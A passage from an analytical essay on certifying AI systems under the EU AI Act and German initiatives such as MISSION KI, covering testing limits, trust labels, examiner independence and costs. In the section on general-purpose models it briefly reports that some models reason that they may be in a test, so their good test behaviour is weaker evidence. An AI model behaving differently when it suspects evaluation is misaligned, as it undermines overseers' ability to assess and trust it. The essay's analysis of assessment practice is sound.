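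The European Commission's proposed reforms to standardisation aim to speed up the development of standards and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for more transparency about how AI standards are developed.

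The objection from 2020 has therefore weakened but still holds for most technical requirements. Until more standards are published, examiners can use guides such as Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog.

### General-purpose models and agents

The methods so far assume that the examiner knows what a system is for. A general-purpose model may write letters for one customer and software for another. An agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps and can operate other programs, may act in ways its developer did not plan. Neither has a fixed set of conditions from which to draw tests. A laboratory can try three million requests, but the 3/n bound holds only for requests of that kind.

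Long tasks make agents harder to test. If an agent makes a serious mistake at one step in a thousand, and the mistakes are independent, it has almost a 10% chance of making at least one in a 100-step task. Examiners therefore have to test whole tasks, which take longer than single answers and depend on the websites and programs that the agent uses. Some recent models also generate reasoning that mentions they may be in a test, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

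One option is to certify a single application, which is the starting point of Fraunhofer's adapted catalogue. For example, a bank might offer an assistant that answers questions about its accounts but cannot transfer money. An examiner can test it with typical and hostile questions and set a limit for wrong answers. The examiner has to repeat the assessment when the bank's supplier replaces the model, and this approach would not help with an assistant that is meant to do anything its user asks.

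For the models themselves, the EU relies largely on rules for the companies that provide them. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers must decide who oversees a serious risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to interpret these duties, and sets out the allocation of responsibilities in a detailed checklist.

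An auditor could work through such a checklist without running the model. The result would remain useful when the provider releases a new version, but it would not include a failure rate or any limit on what the model may do.

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). By October the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for them, according to European Parliament Research. It presents the Code as a comparable tool, but following the Code does not bring the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would. An examiner can reasonably certify how a provider manages risk, or how a model performs in one narrow application, but current tests cannot support a certificate that a general-purpose model is safe in every use.

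## Whether a certificate brings trust, adoption and a competitive edge

A certificate for a factory camera or a bank's assistant has an economic effect only if it changes what somebody buys. Wrobel's argument therefore depends on two conditions: that distrust is what keeps buyers away from AI, and that a certificate overcomes it.

### Distrust as an obstacle

The survey that Wrobel cited in his keynote came from the consultancy BCG. In May 2022, BCG asked 1,005 managers from companies and public bodies in 14 countries what stood in the way of using AI. Between 67% and 78% of them named each of the three main obstacles: distrust, a shortage of expertise and a limited supply of AI products.

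Distrust was therefore common, but at least two-thirds of the managers who named it also named another main obstacle, which a certificate would not remove. Managers could give several answers, and the shares naming the three main obstacles were 67%, 77% and 78%. Even if distrust had the lowest share and overlapped as little as possible with the obstacle at 78%, 45% of all managers would have named both (67 + 78 − 100), which is just over two-thirds of the 67% who named distrust.

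The managers surveyed all had authority over climate or AI in their organisations, so they do not represent business in general, let alone German business. They also answered half a year before ChatGPT came out. Their complaints about distrust do not show that a certificate would reduce it.

People who work with German companies describe a wider range of problems. In the 2023 Fraunhofer white paper *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues called missing or unclear legal requirements a major source of uncertainty for companies. In eco's *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025), Simon Boffen, then deputy head of the federal initiative MISSION KI, blamed isolated data, regulation and a weak data culture for slowing innovation. He added that many smaller firms take a long time to work out what AI they need and find a suitable product.

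These are informed impressions, not survey results, but they suggest a second way certificates could speed up adoption. A company unsure of its legal position may buy a certified product because the certificate reduces its liability risk, whatever its managers feel about AI.

Many consumers, by contrast, never choose the AI system that affects them. A job applicant, for example, cannot choose the software that sorts the applications. A certificate can reassure her about the software, but the employer decides whether to adopt it.

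### From a label to trust

Researchers at TU Dortmund studied how people react to labels for AI. According to the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, they designed a label that looks like the EU's energy label for household appliances and shows how accurate, robust and energy-efficient a model is. They interviewed 16 people, including developers, users and interested laypeople. The participants judged one label, compared it with a second, and compared the format with other ways of presenting the information. Finally, the interviewers asked who should issue labels and which institutions the participants would trust.

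The participants liked the label's clear layout and found no other format as simple and quick to use. But some misunderstood the word "robustness", the weighting of the measurements and the overall score. The participants disagreed about whether labels can create trust. Half doubted that an issuer would be objective and feared bribery or manipulation, which they associated with earlier seals. Nobody could name an obvious authority to issue the label.

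Sixteen interviews cannot show how widespread these views are. The researchers also acknowledge that their recruitment may have skewed the sample and that they may have influenced participants, because they designed the labels. Their label lists measurements of a model, whereas a certificate gives an examiner's verdict on an application. But the doubts about the issuer apply at least as much to a certificate, because a buyer has to trust the verdict.

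A controlled experiment would be stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign buyers to see the same product with or without a certificate, and record who buys it. They could also vary the issuer's name to measure how much of the effect comes from the issuer's reputation. The Dortmund researchers recommend a larger quantitative study in realistic settings.

Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* ("Which certification is helpful for consumers?"), set out eight conditions for a useful voluntary certificate:

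1. There are clear minimum requirements, and independent organisations do the testing.
2. Examiners check both the product and the process behind it. In critical uses they never skip the product test.
3. They examine the AI component, the whole system and the surroundings in which it operates.
4. Examiners have clearly defined skills, and consumer groups help to develop the procedure.
5. Uses with different risks need separate certificates, at a bearable cost.
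6. The company monitors the system continuously, and it is clear when the system needs recertification.
7. Laypeople can understand the certificate, and specialists can look up the details.
8. Anyone can find out who did the testing and which criteria they used.

The conditions are sensible, though they come from expert workshops, not tests with consumers. Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog covers the product, its development and its operation, but it sets no pass marks, so someone else has to set the minimum requirements. Maximilian Poretschkin of Wrobel's institute led the workshops with Gergana Baeva, so the paper gives an insider's view of certification.

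Baeva and colleagues also warn that when anyone can invent a label, shoppers cannot keep track of them all, and many become confused or sceptical. They cite a study of large German online shops in which only 14% of the products labelled as sustainable had a credible seal from an independent body. Two-thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded itself.

### Trust and trustworthiness

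A seal can also make people trust products that don't deserve it. Suppose that 70 out of 100 AI products are sound. A strict examiner passes 63 of these and 3 of the 30 unsound ones, so a buyer who picks a product with the seal has a 95% chance of getting a sound one (63 out of 66). A lax examiner passes all 70 sound products and 24 unsound ones, which lowers the chance to 74% (70 out of 94), hardly better than the 70% a buyer would have with no seal.

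Buyers who cannot tell a strict seal from a lax one will trust both equally. The lax seal then increases sales just as much, and it is cheaper for manufacturers because fewer of them have to improve their products. Issuers could counter this by publishing their criteria and the number of applicants who fail.

In 2019, a member of the EU's expert group on AI raised a more basic objection in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, calling the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. The member still considered the group's guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The objection is fair as a point about language, but it hardly weakens the case for certification if the certificate states only that a system met certain targets in a certain use and that a named company answers for it.

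### The independence of the examiners

The Dortmund interviewees' doubts have some basis in how German AI testing works. Wrobel's institute sells assessments and also influences the standards. His 2022 slides list a seat in the steering group of Germany's roadmap for AI standards and the leadership of its working group on certification. The institute has an interest in standards that require the kind of test it sells. It could also end up assessing a system it had helped to secure.

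Other testers have similar interests. In *Joint Venture* (2022), the inspection company DEKRA announced plans to found a certification provider, CertifAI, with the consultancy PwC and the City of Hamburg's innovation fund. It cited a "gap in the market" and expected the global AI market to grow tenfold by 2028. In its Lobbyregister entry *Umsetzung Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für Künstliche Intelligenz (EU AI Act)* (2024), DEKRA expressly welcomes an AI law based on product testing. Testing companies earn more when the law or the market demands more tests, though this doesn't prove that any verdict was biased.

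However, excluding the people who build learned systems from standards work would be a mistake, because they know how such systems fail. A standard written without them might demand impossible tests or miss the real weaknesses. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, quote an AI scientist who complained that lawyers were drafting AI legislation without enough input from AI experts.

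It makes more sense to separate the roles. An institute can help write a standard and advise companies on it, as long as a different organisation assesses the systems it advised on. Accreditation adds a check on the examiners. Baeva and colleagues argue that if the national accreditation body has approved a certifier, consumers can assume that the certifier's tests follow common standards and the current state of technology. They also suggest a shared and possibly legally protected label for all accredited certifiers. Such a label would deal with the lax seal in the example above, provided that the accreditation body checks how strict the tests are as well as the examiners' qualifications.

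### What became of the MISSION KI seal

The German government's main attempt to put these ideas into practice was MISSION KI. The national academy of engineering, acatech, ran it from May 2023 to December 2025 with €32 million of federal money. Only part of that money went to the seal, because it also paid for links between data spaces, AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern, and help for start-ups.

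On 24 November 2023 the initiative announced the six partners that would develop quality standards for AI and a voluntary seal based on them. They were Fraunhofer IAIS, PwC, CertifAI, the TÜV AI Lab, the electrical engineering association VDE, and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, which VDE had founded with the state of Hesse. The seal was meant for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, which mostly have no legal duties beyond transparency.

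According to acatech's press release *Mission KI* (2023), the seal would give users the missing basis for trusting AI, which would make AI applications more marketable and German companies more competitive. Volker Wissing, then federal minister for digital affairs, said more cautiously that "AI made in Germany" could become an international advantage if the country made it easier for its AI companies to bring good products to market. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Poretschkin spoke for Wrobel's institute and offered its expertise in testing, but did not mention competition. Neither release quotes Wrobel.

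Two years later the partners presented a quality standard and an online testing portal. VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025) describes a procedure that companies can carry out themselves to produce a test report, but it does not mention a seal.

The procedure resembles Fraunhofer's catalogue, which was one of its sources. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI*, a company first describes its system and what it is for. It then rates how much protection the application needs in each of six areas: reliability, cybersecurity, data, non-discrimination, transparency and human oversight. As in the catalogue, reliability is the only area the company can never leave out.

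Next, the company breaks each area down into criteria, indicators and "observables", which it can check directly. It grades each observable from A to D and documents the evidence. The system passes if the combined grades for every criterion reach the level that the protection need requires, which is an A where the need is high. The result applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the purpose, the conditions of use or the software changes significantly.

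This last rule is a strength. It fits the view in *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), a guideline from the German digital industry association Bitkom, that one-time validation cannot make AI trustworthy. But a pass means only that the measures look appropriate, because the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The company may also carry out the whole assessment itself, since an outside check is optional.

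The outcome is therefore a first-party conformity assessment, not a certificate. Baeva and colleagues, Poretschkin among them, had warned in 2023 that companies that assess themselves may set their standards too low or choose criteria that suit them. But self-assessment is cheap, and Heesen and colleagues did not want certificates for non-critical systems. Self-assessment can help a careful developer improve a product, but it gives a sceptical customer little reason to trust it.

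It is unclear how many companies use the standard. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools listed no use cases for it in January 2026, but this is weak evidence because the catalogue relies on user submissions and the standard was only two months old. Some of the partners have since begun selling services. In *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), VDE offers to guide companies through the assessment and promises them more customer trust and support for their market success. By July 2026 the AI Quality & Testing Hub had launched its own product, the AI Quality Testing Framework, according to VDE (2026).

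### Costs and competing seals

Heesen and colleagues had good reason to fear that certification could shut out start-ups and smaller firms, because much of the cost is the same for every company. Suppose an assessment costs €20,000, including staff time, and the supplier earns €500 on each licence. The supplier then needs 40 additional sales to recover the cost. A start-up that sells 100 licences a year would have to increase its sales by 40%, while a large company that sells 10,000 would need an increase of only 0.4%. If the product requires a new assessment every year, both companies need those 40 extra sales every year.

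Kutz and colleagues heard similar concerns in interviews with eight experts from manufacturing, education, consulting and business associations. The experts wanted certification to be feasible for companies of every size, with special support for smaller ones, and to demand no more than is technically necessary. They also feared that a shortage of certifiers could delay new products. *Trustworthy AI*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), likewise observes that many smaller companies lack the technical and financial means to meet regulatory requirements.

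A seal may also be worth more to a small company than to a large one, because customers already know the large one. Nora Dörr, who managed VDE's part in MISSION KI, expects the standard to help start-ups and smaller firms in particular, with both development and marketing. Self-assessment keeps the cost low enough for a start-up, but an unknown company needs an independent examiner most, since customers have little reason to trust its own assessment.

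A seal is also worth less when buyers have to choose between many of them. Besides Munich Re's CertAI, a company can apply for the seal described in TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), TÜV SÜD's test mark for low-risk AI, or a certification from the Austrian research company Know Center.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| MISSION KI standard | Six areas, from reliability to human oversight | The company, with an optional outside check |
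| CertAI | The product and the process behind it | Munich Re, with technical help from Fraunhofer IAIS |
| TÜV Saarland seal | Quality and traceability of the AI system | TÜV Saarland |
| TÜV SÜD test mark | Robustness, functional safety, data processing and energy efficiency, among others | TÜV SÜD |
| Know Center certification | Data protection, fairness, human oversight, sustainability, economic viability and "digital sovereignty", among others | Know Center |

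The issuers of these schemes all promise some form of quality or trustworthiness, but a buyer cannot use their seals to compare products assessed under different schemes. The schemes also differ in how long a result stays valid. Know Center's certification lasts 24 months if the company keeps monitoring itself, while a MISSION KI result lapses with the first significant change to the software. Competition between issuers could improve the tests, but it could also win business for the issuer that is easiest to satisfy.

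### From trust to a market advantage

Boffen, who promoted MISSION KI, argued that companies using its standard would stand out through comparable quality criteria and so become more competitive. In *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, Wissing, another promoter, wanted the same for AI providers and also hoped the standard would help the brands "AI made in Germany" and "made in Europe" succeed.

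A certificate gives a competitive edge only until rivals have comparable proof of quality. MISSION KI's testing tool is open source, so an American supplier can follow the same procedure as a German one. German firms might adopt it sooner because they know the partners and the language, but this would give them only a small head start.

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, social scientists at TU Dortmund, doubt that trustworthiness drives the AI market at all. They analysed policy documents and research and conducted 19 interviews with 16 German AI experts between October 2021 and March 2022. They conclude that politicians have driven the debate about an ethical German or European AI more than developers have, and that its impact has been limited. In the subtitle of a related study, announced in TU Dortmund's *Trustworthy AI Made in Germany and Europe*, they asked whether the idea was a "unique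 feature or sales gimmick".

Their main explanation is that companies want to be first to market, and ethical checks take time. They point to software for assessing and recruiting staff, where some pioneers gained a considerable market advantage even though their products demonstrably discriminated against certain groups.

The example is a serious problem for the claim that trustworthy products succeed on their own, but less so for certification. Customers may have been unable to see that the software discriminated, and an independent test could have shown them. Whether they would then have paid more for a fairer product, or waited longer for it, is a separate question. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and the AI Act, and the interviewees were AI experts rather than the people who decide what companies buy.

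acatech, VDE, Boffen and Wissing all predict that certification will bring a competitive advantage, but in these statements none of them gives a figure for the sales, exports or adoption gained. Fraunhofer IAIS also tells potential clients that proven quality creates competitive advantages, but doesn't say how large they are.

A fair way to measure a certificate's effect on sales would be to offer free assessments to a randomly chosen half of the suppliers who apply, then compare the sales of the two halves. Comparing companies that have a certificate with companies that don't would be less reliable, because well-run companies are more likely to seek one and would probably sell more even without it. A publicly funded programme like MISSION KI would have been well placed to run such a trial.
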